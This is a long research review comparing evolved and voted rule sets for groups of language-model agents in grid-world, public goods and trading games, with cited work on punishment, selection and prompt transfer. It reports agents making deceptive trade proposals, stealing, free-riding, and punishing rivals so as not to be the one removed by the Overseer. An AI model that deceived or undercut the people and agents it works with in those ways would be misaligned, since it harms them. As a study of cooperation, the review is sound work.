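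On average across five Claude models, the safety lead raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. The document raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32. A single agent outperformed the ordinary team by 24 points, so the combination fully closed that gap. About three quarters of the lead's effect came from getting someone to test the finished program and fix what was wrong. The document didn't change how often agents tested, but Srinivasan and colleagues think it made agents' individual decisions more cautious.

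Neither telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety nor having agents review each other's work reliably closed the gap. This matters for constitutions because a shared rule such as "make sure the project succeeds" has the same form as the instruction about personal responsibility. A group chat gave mixed results, with some improvement in the two most capable models. The combination of lead and document also worked best on a second programming task, a news recommender, although it only partly closed the gap for one model. All the agents were Claude models, and the study measured safety, so the size of these effects may not carry over to gathering wood.

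The equivalent in the grid-world would be a coordinator that tells teammates where to go while they work in silence. This could keep the useful part of communication while spending few turns on messages, as the evolved rules do. But the Overseer removes the agent with the fewest deposits, so a coordinator that spent its turns sending instructions would probably be removed first.

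## Do evolved rules beat rules that the agents vote for?

Evolved rules beat voted ones in two of the three games where Niranjani and colleagues compared them, and neither kind helped in the third. But the evolved rules came last when the researchers changed the payoffs of one game and kept the old rules. The comparison also favored the evolved rules, because the search was given a fuller description of the game than the voters were and allowed rules to be tested before the scored games began.

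### How the agents voted

The study had three conditions. Some groups played without a constitution. Others received an evolved constitution before the first turn and kept it throughout. In the third condition, called deliberation, groups started with a blank constitution and wrote their own as they played. Each condition had ten runs in each game, and the same language model played every agent.

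Every ten turns, each deliberating agent could propose up to two amendments. An amendment could add, change or repeal a rule, and needed a written justification. All the agents then voted, and an amendment passed if more agents voted for it than against it. Adopted rules went into every agent's prompt, in the same place as an evolved constitution.

The term "deliberation" overstates what happened here, because the agents voted on proposals without discussing them first. The software includes a debate phase, but Niranjani and colleagues switched it off in all their runs.

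The first vote also seems to have come only at turn 10. By then, a third of all the play in the public goods game is over, because the Overseer hasn't removed anyone yet. A group that contributed nothing for ten rounds and then voted to contribute everything would score at most 0.433, compared with 0.475 for a group that contributed everything from the start. The late start could explain some of the voters' disadvantage, but they would have fallen short even without it.

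### Results in the three games

These are the average Stability Scores, calculated from the results of the individual runs:

| Game | No constitution | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-world | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.420 | 0.438 |

In the grid-world, groups with voted rules completed 70% of their projects, compared with 62% for groups without a constitution and 92% for groups with evolved rules. Groups with voted rules averaged 1.6 attacks or thefts per game, and half of these happened in a single game. The difference in completion between voted rules and no constitution could easily be chance (*p* = 0.18), but the difference between voted and evolved rules is too large to be easily explained by chance.

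Voting clearly helped in the public goods game, where it raised the score by 0.040. The evolved rules raised it by 0.136, more than three times as much. Scores also varied much less under the evolved rules, but Niranjani and colleagues point out that this is expected, because all ten groups with evolved rules shared one fixed constitution, while the ten voting groups each wrote their own.

None of the differences in trading is statistically significant, but the scores obscure a difference in behaviour. The score formula implies that conflict (the share of proposals that were deceptive or that someone rejected) averaged about 0.05 under voted rules, 0.12 under evolved rules and 0.14 without a constitution. Lower conflict raised the voting groups' scores, but they also completed less of their goals, which roughly cancelled out the gain.

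The evolved trading rules have an obvious weakness in that they can make a trader give away goods it needs. They require a trader to accept any offer of a good it needs if it holds enough of the good requested in return. A trader that needs eight units of grain and holds exactly eight could therefore trade some away.

A voting group got the highest score in all thirty trading games, 0.511, but it was probably lucky. Its constitution placed weak traders on a "performance improvement plan", which doesn't exist in the game.

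### Commands and policies

The evolved constitution for the public goods game has three rules, each naming an action that a player can take. Players contribute ten tokens every round. They spend one token to punish a player who contributed less than ten in the previous round, with a limit of one punishment token per round. They also announce each round that they will contribute ten.

The voted constitution with the highest score in the main public goods comparison (0.419) also has three rules, but they read like tax law:

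- Players must contribute between 1% and 10% of their wealth each round, and contributions outside this range are adjusted automatically.
- When inequality passes a threshold, 5% of the communal wealth goes to the poorest quarter of players.
- A player whose wealth falls below 20% of the average receives a one-time payment from the communal pool.

The game didn't adjust contributions, keep a communal reserve or pay relief, so players could only read the rules and decide what to do. The minimum contribution was also very low, at 1% of a player's wealth, or one token for a player with 100.

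Niranjani and colleagues call the evolved rules behavioural directives and the voted ones governance policies. The same contrast appears in the grid-world, where the best voted constitution has seven rules about penalties, mentors, bonuses and guaranteed shares of communal resources, none of which the game provides. The group that wrote it still scored 0.433, almost as much as the weakest group with evolved rules. Perhaps the repeated demand for regular contributions kept its agents working, but one good game is weak evidence.

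The voting instructions may have encouraged this legislative style. They tell agents that their "society" is reviewing its "constitution", and ask about gaps and unhelpful rules. They don't list the actions available in the game or explain that the game can't enforce penalties. All three games used the same template.

Agents can also vote on binding laws. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents shared a fishery and proposed laws as short Python programs. The software tested each law on a copy of the game, showed voters a summary of its effects, and ran it every round if a majority approved. Laws could cap catches, move resources between agents or expel a member.

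When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% without lawmaking to 75% with it. This result is fairly uncertain because it is no longer significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons. When the lake could barely feed everyone or couldn't feed everyone, lawmaking made no significant difference. Enforcement may help voted rules, but it doesn't guarantee that agents will pass the laws they need.

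### What the search knew and the voters didn't

The search prompt described the public goods game in full, including the scoring formula. It also identified full contribution as the best outcome for the group.

The voters had less information. Their game prompt gave example payoffs for full contribution and for free-riding, so they could have worked out that full contribution was best for the group, but nobody told them this or showed them the formula. The prompt also warned them that they had to accumulate wealth to survive, which gave them a reason to keep their tokens.

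The two methods also differed in how much practice they allowed. The search could test a rule in one game and drop it before the scored games, while a voting group's mistakes affected its scored game. Each new group also started from scratch, without the lessons earlier groups had learned.

The results therefore don't isolate the effect of who writes the rules. Giving the voters the same description that the search received would help, as would playing their finished constitutions from the first turn of new games. Researchers could also give a language model the search's prompt and ask for one constitution without any trials. If it also wrote "contribute 10 tokens each round", the advantage would come from the prompt rather than from evolution.

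### When contributing destroys value

Niranjani and colleagues also tested what happens when the incentives change. The search had developed its rules with a multiplier of *m* = 1.5, at which every ten tokens contributed become 15. They then ran all three conditions at *m* = 1.5, 1 and 0.75, and kept the evolved constitution unchanged. The table gives the average score, with the average final wealth per player in brackets:

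| Multiplier | No constitution | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 (284 tokens) | 0.380 (338 tokens) | 0.470 (444 tokens) |
| 1 | 0.422 (261 tokens) | 0.465 (292 tokens) | 0.475 (300 tokens) |
| 0.75 | 0.513 (251 tokens) | 0.536 (263 tokens) | 0.477 (226 tokens) |

The row for 1.5 repeats the main comparison in new runs, and the averages are almost the same. Individual games differed between runs, even with the same random seed. For example, one voting group scored 0.396 in the first run and 0.327 in the second.

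With a multiplier of 0.75, players who all contribute ten tokens get back only 7.5 each, so they would do better to keep their tokens. But the evolved rule requires them to contribute ten whatever the multiplier is. The players obeyed it almost completely, and the evolved constitution went from first place to last.

The evolved rules' score barely changed because it measures players' wealth relative to what full contribution would yield at the same multiplier. When the multiplier fell from 1.5 to 0.75, average wealth under the evolved rules halved, while the score rose slightly.

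The results are easier to interpret on the scale used in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025), which runs from what a group would earn if nobody contributed to what it would earn if everybody did. In this game at *m* = 1.5, those endpoints are 300 and 450 tokens per player. The evolved rules achieve 96% of the possible gain and the voted rules 25%. Groups without a constitution score −11%, which means they earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed or punished.

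### Did the voters respond to the incentives?

Niranjani and colleagues conclude that the voted rules change with the incentives, because voting groups saw the multiplier they were playing under and outscored groups without a constitution at every setting. Readers can check this conclusion by using the published tables to estimate how much each group contributed.

Players receive 1,800 tokens in total over a game, after allowing for those whom the Overseer removes. Each contributed token then changes the group's wealth by *m* − 1. Each token spent on punishment destroys four. If players contribute *K* tokens and spend *T* on punishment, their total wealth at the end is

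*W* = 1,800 + (*m* − 1)*K* − 4*T*.

The gap between the productivity *P* and the score *S* gives the amount of punishment. Survival always adds 0.1 in this game, and conflict is *T* divided by 2,400, so

*T* = 12,000 × (0.5*P* + 0.1 − *S*).

With *T* known, the wealth formula gives *K*, except at *m* = 1, where contributions don't affect total wealth. These are the resulting estimates:

| Condition | Tokens contributed per player per round, *m* = 1.5 | The same, *m* = 0.75 | Punishment tokens per game, *m* = 1.5 | The same, *m* = 1 | The same, *m* = 0.75 |
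|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constitution | 1.4 | 0.1 | 55 | 58 | 72 |
| Voted rules | 3.4 | 3.5 | 20 | 11 | 16 |
| Evolved rules | 9.7 | 9.8 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The published scores are rounded, so the estimates could be off by a few tokens, but the pattern is clear. Groups without a constitution responded to the incentives and almost stopped contributing when contributions destroyed value. Voting groups contributed about a third of their tokens whether contributing helped or hurt the group.

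At a multiplier of 0.75, the voting groups lost about 155 more tokens to the pool than the groups without rules. They still finished richer because they saved about 225 tokens by punishing less, and their moderate contributions never cost them much. The published examples of voted rules all come from the main comparison, so they don't show whether voters wrote different rules when the multiplier changed. If they did, the change had little effect on how much players gave.

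### Does punishment explain the evolved rules' success?

Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of the evolved rules' lead to punishment. The evolved constitution requires players to punish free-riders, which none of the voted constitutions do. The researchers describe costly punishment as the standard way to sustain cooperation in social dilemmas.

However, players under the evolved rules hardly ever punished anyone. The evidence is clearest at *m* = 1, where only punishment can bring the group's total wealth below 1,800 tokens. Groups without a constitution ended about 231 tokens short on average, which corresponds to 58 punishment tokens. Calculating the number from the gap between their productivity and their score also gives 58. Both methods give 11 for the voting groups. The methods use different numbers from the tables, so their agreement is good evidence that punishment took place,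 although the paper's appendix reports zero conflict in all these runs.

Under the evolved rules, nothing is missing in nine of the ten games at *m* = 1, and the result of the tenth matches what a single punishment token would produce. Groups whose constitution required punishment thus almost never used it, while groups that had no rule about it punished often.

Obedience to the first rule is enough to explain the evolved score. Full contribution without punishment scores 0.475, and the actual averages at *m* = 1.5 were 0.472 and 0.470. The punishment rule can therefore account for very little of the score, unless it is why players obeyed the first rule.

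The threat of punishment can work even if nobody carries it out. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had groups of four people play ten rounds with the option to punish each other and ten without it. More than half of the players contributed nothing in the last round when they couldn't punish. When they could, and groups stayed together, 82.5% contributed everything in the last round. Fehr and Gächter attribute the increase to the credible threat that free-riders face. In a later experiment with 50 rounds, people needed little punishment to keep contributions high. Gächter says in Live Science's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* that "punishment just works as a threat" in the long run.

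The punishment threatened in the evolved constitution was usually larger than the gain from free-riding. With six players and *m* = 1.5, a free-rider gains 7.5 tokens but loses 15 if the other five each spend a token on punishment.

Some of the results are hard to explain by deterrence, though. At *m* = 0.75, once only three players remain, a player who withholds everything earns 15 tokens in a round and loses six if both others punish. The remaining nine are still more than the 7.5 it would earn by obeying the rule. A player who cared only about its payoff would therefore stop contributing for the last ten rounds, even if it expected punishment every time. If all three did so, they would withhold 300 tokens, but in the actual games players withheld fewer than 50 over all 40 rounds.

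Players also seem to have punished less than the rule required. In the worst game under the evolved rules at *m* = 1.5, they held back at least 175 tokens but spent no more than about 15 on punishment. If everyone had followed the rule, they would probably have spent at least twice as much.

Language models may also respond to such incentives less than people do. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes in a ten-round public goods game. People typically contribute less as the rounds go on, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose, and the models kept contributing even when the prompt told them it was the final round. Teo concludes that the models recognise the type of game but don't reason through the particular one they are playing. These models are older than the one in the constitution study, but a model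 that plays this way might well contribute ten tokens simply because its prompt says to.

Obedience is therefore the better explanation, although the tables don't rule out that the threat helped. Running the games without the punishment rule, and again with only that rule, would probably settle the question, but Niranjani and colleagues report neither test.

Punishment in groups without a constitution may have had little to do with cooperation. The Overseer removes the poorest player, and for each token a player spends on punishment, the target loses three. A player near the bottom can therefore avoid removal by making a rival poorer than itself. This would explain why punishment was most common at *m* = 0.75, where hardly anyone contributed and there was little cooperation to enforce.

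### Why did no group vote for punishment?

Niranjani and colleagues report that agents never proposed costly punishment in thirty deliberation runs. They suggest that a self-governing group is reluctant to pass sanctions against its own members, and that this reluctance does not limit an outside search.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only the public goods game has a punishment action, so only ten of the thirty groups could have adopted the rule in its usual form. Niranjani and colleagues also counted rules by searching for keywords in the constitutions that groups adopted, so they would have missed any proposal that lost the vote.

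In Rehm's fishery, laws that would expel an identifiable member made up 16.9% of all proposals, but voters passed only 1.6% of them. In a controlled test, Rehm showed the models versions of one expulsion law. It passed 8% of the time when the summary named the agent who would have to leave at once, and 55% when the expulsion would come later and the summary named nobody. These results support the idea that agents are reluctant to approve sanctions against each other, but they also suggest that agents may still propose them and that the wording of the ballot can change the result.

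The voters in the constitution study included some kind of penalty in 29 of their 30 final constitutions, but left it to the game or the Overseer to impose. In an experiment with people (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2011, *Self-Organization for Collective Action*), most groups chose central penalties of this kind when these were cheap and large enough to deter free-riding. The preference is sensible if someone enforces the penalties, but the language-model voters had nobody to do it.

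People will also vote for the right to punish each other. In the same experiment, most opposed it at first but became more willing with experience, and most groups preferred it to a central scheme that cost 40% of the possible gain from cooperation. The language-model groups voted only four times in a 40-round game, which may not have been enough experience for their votes to shift.

Language models may prefer gentler methods than punishment. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let agents spend tokens to reward or punish each other in a public goods game. Every model tested rewarded more than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished. People in a similar experiment punished more often than they rewarded. The public goods game in the constitution study had no action for rewarding another player, which may be why many of its voting groups wrote rules for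 redistribution that the game couldn't carry out.

The claim that evolution "reliably discovers" punishment is also too strong, since it rests on one published constitution for one game. The prompts encouraged the search to consider punishment. The search prompt listed it among the available actions, and a second prompt had a model judge whether the rules helped players resist free-riding and whether they used punishment strategically.

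Leaving punishment out may not have been a mistake. Alsobay and colleagues ran public goods games with 7,100 people under 360 different conditions. In the first and larger set of conditions, the option to punish raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but groups ended up with less on average because punishment is expensive. Depending on the conditions, the option raised groups' normalised earnings by as much as 43% or cut them by as much as 44%, so a group that doesn't know which effect to expect has good reason to hesitate before allowing punishment.

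### Evolve first, then vote

Niranjani and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, though they haven't tested this yet. A search would write the first constitution, and the agents could then amend it as conditions change. This is a sensible response to their results, because the group would have good rules from the first round at *m* = 1.5 and could repeal the rule requiring contributions at *m* = 0.75.

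Other research supports making rules easy to revise. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, tested seven ways of organising language-model agents, each based on a historical government. One arrangement, in which a reviewer can send plans back for revision, was the best of the seven with one model, completing 88% of tasks, but the worst with another, completing 27%. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that designers should keep monitoring any rules they give to a population of agents, because the agents will adapt to them in ways nobody intended.

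Whether the combination works will depend partly on what the voters see. If they see only the Stability Score, a group that contributes everything at *m* = 0.75 will look as successful as one at 1.5. They would need to see their falling wealth, or a comparison with what they would earn by keeping their tokens. They would also have to act on that information, but the voting groups in the sweep knew the multiplier and still contributed a third of their tokens at 0.75. Rehm's agents often voted down laws that might have saved their group.

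Voters might also find it easier to choose between complete plans than to write amendments. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), candidates drafted policies for managing a shared resource, and the other agents elected one of them. Groups with an elected policy did better in welfare and survival than groups with a fixed leader or no leader. A search could similarly keep several good constitutions and let the agents choose among them.

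Voting may not be necessary for a change this simple. A rule to contribute ten tokens if the multiplier is above 1, and nothing otherwise, would have worked at both 1.5 and 0.75. Every game in the search had the same multiplier, so including that condition could not improve a candidate's score. Testing each candidate at several multipliers would have rewarded it. Voting would be more useful for changes that nobody thought to include in the search.

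## Do the rules still work on new maps, with other models or with selfish agents?

The evolved grid-world rules kept working when the resources moved, but the new maps were probably much like the old one. Neither constitution study tried its rules on a second language model. In other tasks, prompts tuned for one model sometimes help a new model and sometimes harm it. Selfish agents are the hardest case. The evolved rules for the public goods game can deter one free-rider if everyone else obeys, but not two.

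### New maps

Niranjani and colleagues tested the grid-world constitution with ten random seeds. A seed is a number that sets a game's random choices, including where the resources are. Scores ranged from 0.438 to 0.500, and the lowest was higher than the best score without a constitution, 0.417.

The rules also worked in a different version of the game. The first study had tested essentially the same seven rules in a shorter game where each message used up a turn, and agents completed about 90% of the projects in both versions. This is good evidence that the rules carry over to a closely related game, but not that a new search would find the same rules.

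The ten maps were a mild test. According to every agent's prompt, the wood is in the top-left area, near the shelter, and the stone and gems are in the top-right, so a new seed presumably moves resources only within those areas. The scores also show no sign that some maps were harder than others. Groups without a constitution scored worst, at 0.037, on the same seed where groups with the evolved rules scored best.

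A larger map could expose weaknesses in the rules. Suppose agents take Deposit First to mean that they must deliver each unit before gathering another. If the resource is one square from the building site, delivering five units then takes 20 turns, compared with 8 for an agent that carries all five at once. If it is ten squares away, delivering them takes 110 turns instead of 26, which is longer than the whole game. Keeping quiet about resources would also do more harm on a larger map. An agent sees nine squares at a time, which is a quarter of the current grid but only about 2% of a 20 × 20 one, so a teammate's report could save a long search.

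Nobody has published a test of a constitution evolved for one game in another game. Niranjani and colleagues list a "universal" version of their search, which plays every candidate in all three games, but give no results for it. Even within one game, changing the payoffs can hurt the rules' performance more than changing the map, as happened with the public goods rules when contributions began to destroy value.

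### Other models

In both studies, GPT-OSS-120B wrote the rules and followed them. The search therefore kept whatever raised that model's scores, including rules that correct its habits. With the helpful, harmless and honest rules, GPT-OSS agents spent most of their actions on messages and gifts, so a rule against unnecessary broadcasts was valuable, but a model that rarely sends messages would gain nothing from it. The rules may also lack instructions that other models need, because adding them wouldn't have raised GPT-OSS's scores. For example, a more literal model might obey "Do NOT move or gather on that turn" and never walk to the building site.

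The closest evidence is that prompts optimised for one model can work badly on another. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), researchers tuned prompts for correcting grammar, trying about a hundred candidates per model, roughly as many as in the constitution search. A prompt tuned for the small model Qwen3-8B raised that model's score from 50.7 to 52.3, but one tuned for Google's Gemini lowered it to 23.6 because Qwen3-8B then missed most of the errors.

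Most changes are smaller. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved prompts between models on a test of whether one statement follows from another, and accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. The effect depended on the direction of the move, so a prompt may work when moved from model A to model B but fail when moved from B to A. A tuned prompt doesn't always help even the model it was tuned for. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested six prompt-tuning methods on chess puzzles with eight models. Some scores rose, some didn't change, and some fell.

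How well an optimised prompt transfers to another model seems to depend on what it contains. *APO-DD* (2026) optimised prompts on one model for sorting a busy chat into separate conversations, then moved them to another model. Prompts with improved task instructions nearly always beat the untuned starting prompt on the new model. Prompts that changed only the chat's layout usually did worse than the starting prompt, although they had helped the first model. In *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026), prompts with general advice for answering questions about images also transferred well. They beat a prompt that a rival method had tuned directly on the new model, though the method that produced them got the best results when it tuned a prompt on the new model itself.

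Prompts can also be too short to transfer to other models. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts down to the minimum that one model needed. The shortest version for a Qwen model failed on all five other models. A longer version of about 97 tokens (word fragments) worked on all of them, with an average accuracy of 93%.

Moving a prompt to a stronger model is usually safer than moving it between equally strong models. In *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) evolved prompts by testing them on the cheapest model available, with a strong model proposing the changes, and then gave them to more expensive models. In 36 of 48 comparisons, the prompt did at least as well as one evolved on the expensive model itself, and the search was at least five times cheaper. Prompts evolved on cheap models were typically longer and contained more commands and prohibitions,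 which Oved and colleagues think a stronger model can exploit.

This is fairly encouraging for evolved constitutions, which are mostly explicit commands about the task. Any capable model can follow a rule like "Contribute 10 tokens each round." The rules about messages are less likely to be useful elsewhere, because their value depends on how much the new model talks. But all these prompt studies tested one model working alone on questions with known answers, while agents in a group also depend on each other's habits.

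*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows that replacing one agent with a different model can make a group miss a shared target. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below the target of 120, a catastrophe may destroy everything they kept. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents almost always paid 2 each and never missed the target. When a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of them, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

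The Qwen agent typically contributed 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the pool at 118. Qwen agents skipped the last contribution just as often when the group needed it as when it didn't, so this doesn't seem to have been calculated selfishness. A constitution for mixed groups should therefore leave some margin, for example by setting contributions slightly above the exact share. Missed contributions matter less in the public goods game, where the group loses only half a token for each one missing.

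### One selfish agent in an obedient group

Agents that work for different people may have goals that conflict with the group's rules. Huynh and colleagues used a single sentence to tell agents that only their own final payoff mattered to them. In games with no risk of catastrophe, where contributing helps nobody, Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution fell from 18 units to 0.3. It still contributed its full share when the risk was high. A constitution has to influence agents despite instructions like this in the same prompt.

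That problem did not arise in the constitution searches, because they gave all six agents the same rules and ranked the rules by the group's score. This is a form of group selection. Under individual selection, each agent has its own strategy, and the strategies that spread are those that score highest for the agents using them.

Group selection and individual selection can favour opposite rules in the same game. In the public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, one unpunished free-rider cuts the group's total for the round from 90 tokens to 85, so group selection favours full contribution. But the free-rider gets 22.5 tokens while the others get 12.5 each, so individual selection favours withholding. If a second player copies the first, the two get 20 each and the remaining contributors get 10. Free-riders keep getting ten tokens more than contributors until all six players withhold and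 get only 10 each.

The evolved constitution's defence is its punishment rule, under which each obedient player takes three tokens from a free-rider in the following round. With *n* players left, withholding gains 10 × (1 − 1.5/*n*) tokens, so the number of punishers needed to make it unprofitable is:

| Players left | Gain from withholding | Punishers needed | Other players available |
|---|---|---|---|
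| 6 | 7.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

A lone free-rider should lose by withholding if everyone else follows the rule. But in the second half of the game, when four or fewer players remain, the free-rider gains by withholding unless every other player punishes it. It also gains by withholding in the last round, because the punishment would come a round too late.

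Two free-riders can defeat the rule from the start. The constitution limits each player to one punishment token per round, so the four obedient players can remove 12 tokens in total. If they punish both free-riders equally, each loses 6 tokens, less than the 7.5 it gained. The game itself allows a player to spend three tokens on punishment, so a single punisher could remove nine from a free-rider and make withholding unprofitable. The search did little to favor this stronger rule, because its test groups contained no selfish agents and its score counted punishment as conflict.

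Punishing uses up a token each time, so players are also tempted to contribute fully but leave the punishing to others. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) call this second-order free-riding in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Players who do this can spread without immediate harm, but once few punishers are left, ordinary free-riding becomes profitable again. The rule is therefore not an evolutionarily stable norm, because an agent can gain by switching away from it.

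The grid-world rules are probably less vulnerable to selfish agents. The Overseer removes whoever has deposited least, so even a selfish agent has a reason to deposit. An attempted theft takes one unit but succeeds only 40% of the time, so it yields 0.4 units on average, while gathering on a resource square yields one. Stealing therefore makes sense mainly when the nearest resource is far away. Neither constitution study tested this, but replacing one of the six agents with a selfish one would be a simple way to do so.

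### When each agent's strategy evolves

Huynh and colleagues cite *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Celiktemel and colleagues, 2026), which directly compares individual and group selection. Cooperation collapsed when prompts evolved under individual selection but persisted under group selection.

Population size can also change the result. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their mixed games to simulate agents that copy higher earners. When the whole population was one group of six, copying favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, these groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, copying favoured the fair-sharing Gemini model at moderate and high risk. An agent that causes its own group to fail may still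 earn more than its groupmates, but it earns less than agents in successful groups.

A larger population wouldn't protect the public goods constitution in the same way. That game has no target for a group to miss, so without punishment a player always does better by withholding contributions, whichever group they join.

A constitution that works for six agents may need stronger enforcement in a larger group. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), selfish strategies took over in groups of 64 in all three games tested. In groups of four, selection between groups preserved much more cooperation in two of the three games.

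#### The donor game

Vallinder and Hughes used the donor game in an early experiment on individual selection among language models. They gave each of 12 agents ten units. In each of 12 rounds, they paired the agents at random, and one agent in each pair decided how much to give the other, who received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so an agent could benefit from giving only through its reputation, which others judged by its past actions. The six richest agents survived each generation, and six new ones wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. The experiment ran for ten generations.

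*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) summarises results that differed by model. Cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and declined among GPT-4o agents, and runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash often collapsed. When agents could punish, Claude agents did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. These models are now old, but the differences suggest that the same punishment rule could help one model's agents and hurt another's.

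It is hard to tell how much of the change came from selection. New agents may tend to write kinder or more suspicious strategies than the ones they read, so cooperation would drift even if survival were random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a neutral condition without selection to separate these effects. The constitution search could use the same control, because its first rewrite of the adversarial rules already introduced cooperative gathering, which may reflect GPT-OSS's tendency to write such rules more than selection by score.

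Studies also differ on whether cooperation lasts among LLM agents. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) is a preliminary study in which agents choose between cheap and expensive meals. Defectors took over by the second iteration when the setup had no explicit punishment values. But *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* found that cooperation lasted through 100 generations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma among 50 GPT-4o agents, though its stability depended on which agents were connected.

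#### Newer models in the prisoner's dilemma

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested four newer models with a Moran process, a standard model of selection in a small population. At each step, a copy of one agent replaces an agent chosen at random, and agents that earn more are more likely to be copied. This repeats until only one type is left. A type with no advantage takes over with a probability equal to its starting share.

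Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and turned them into programs. In a population of 12 agents, four of each type, cooperative strategies took over most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral ones narrowly led in the other two. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, aggressive strategies took over between 12% and 65% of the time, compared with the 67% expected by chance.

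Based on the published payoffs for Claude Sonnet 4.6's basic strategies, a cooperative agent would average about 2.2 points per round and an aggressive one about 1.3 when eight agents are aggressive. The cooperative strategies cooperated with each other 99% of the time but with aggressive ones only 30% of the time, so they were hard to exploit.

The rule "Contribute 10 tokens each round" applies regardless of what other agents do. A constitution that has to survive individual selection should probably make cooperation depend on others' behavior. This is easier with two players, because refusing to cooperate hurts only the defector. In a public goods game, a player who stops contributing hurts everyone, so the response needs to target the free-rider, as punishment does.

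Aggressive strategies did better when moves were noisy and when the models were asked to criticise and improve their own strategies. When each move had a 10% chance of flipping and most agents started out aggressive, aggression won in 52% to 77% of runs. A constitution that tells agents to retaliate should therefore allow for mistakes. Without noise, asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 to improve its own strategies raised aggression's success rate from 12% to 59% when most agents started out aggressive. A search that improved each agent's strategy separately might have a similar effect. The Moran process is a milder test because it only spreads existing strategies and doesn't create new ones that exploit the others.

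#### Selection when cooperation pays

*CoopEval* tested what selection does when the game gives selfish agents a reason to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of six language models and let the shares of the better-earning models grow for 1,000 steps, much as successful norms spread in the right-of-way example. The payoffs use the same scale as before, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates:

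| Mechanism | Average payoff before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, selection drove out the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, because the others exploited them. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removed the models that handled the mechanism badly, including GPT-4o. The remaining models cooperated almost all the time. The test chose among six existing models and didn't evolve new strategies. Tewolde and colleagues point out that everyone defecting is still a stable outcome under all of these mechanisms, so a population that started that way might keep defecting.

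A written rule to contribute, with no enforcement, leaves the payoffs the same as having no mechanism. Agents that ignored the rule would earn more than those that followed it, and would spread. If the game enforced a contract that made withholding unprofitable, selection would favour agents that contributed, even if they disregarded the constitution.

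## Is it better to evolve code than written instructions?

Code takes less compute to run than written instructions and is easier to test, but there is no direct evidence that it makes a group coordinate better. No study seems to have compared an evolved constitution with an evolved program in the same game. Some of the best results for code also come from programs that had information about the whole game, which the agents in the constitution studies lacked.

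### What changes when the rule is a program

Playing a game in the 40-turn grid-world with a constitution takes up to 180 model calls. In Gallego's version of Cleanup, ten agents make 10,000 moves per game, and a finished program chooses all of them without calling a model. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) call the two kinds of player text agents and code agents, and point out that text agents are slower, more expensive, and harder to interpret or modify.

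A program also does the same thing every time it gets the same input, unless its code includes random choices. A designer can put an agent carrying wood three squares from the building site and confirm with one test that it walks there. A language model following written instructions might deliver the wood nine times in that situation and send a message the tenth. A program's scores still vary from map to map, but executing it adds no further randomness.

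A drawback of evolving code is that someone has to build an interface between the program and the game. The program can use only the information and actions that the interface provides, whereas a written rule can refer to "a nearby teammate" and let the model work out who counts. Gallego's interface gives the program the position of every agent, apple and wall, along with ready-made functions such as one that finds the way to the nearest apple.

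Programs can follow a description fairly well. *PopGen (2026)* used a language model to turn descriptions of behaviour into practice partners for other agents. Partners written as code followed their descriptions better than neural networks trained on model-written rewards.

### Write, check, play and revise

Gallego's search for programs has four steps:

1. A language model writes a Python program from a description of the game and the interface.
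2. A checker rejects forbidden operations, such as opening files, and runs the program for 50 steps to catch errors. If it fails, the model sees the error message and tries again.
3. All ten agents run the program in games with five different random seeds.
4. The model receives the program and its results, and writes an improved version.

The model revises its first program three times. All the agents share one program, but they can behave differently because the program has access to each agent's number. For example, it can assign agents 0 and 1 to clean the river while the others pick apples.

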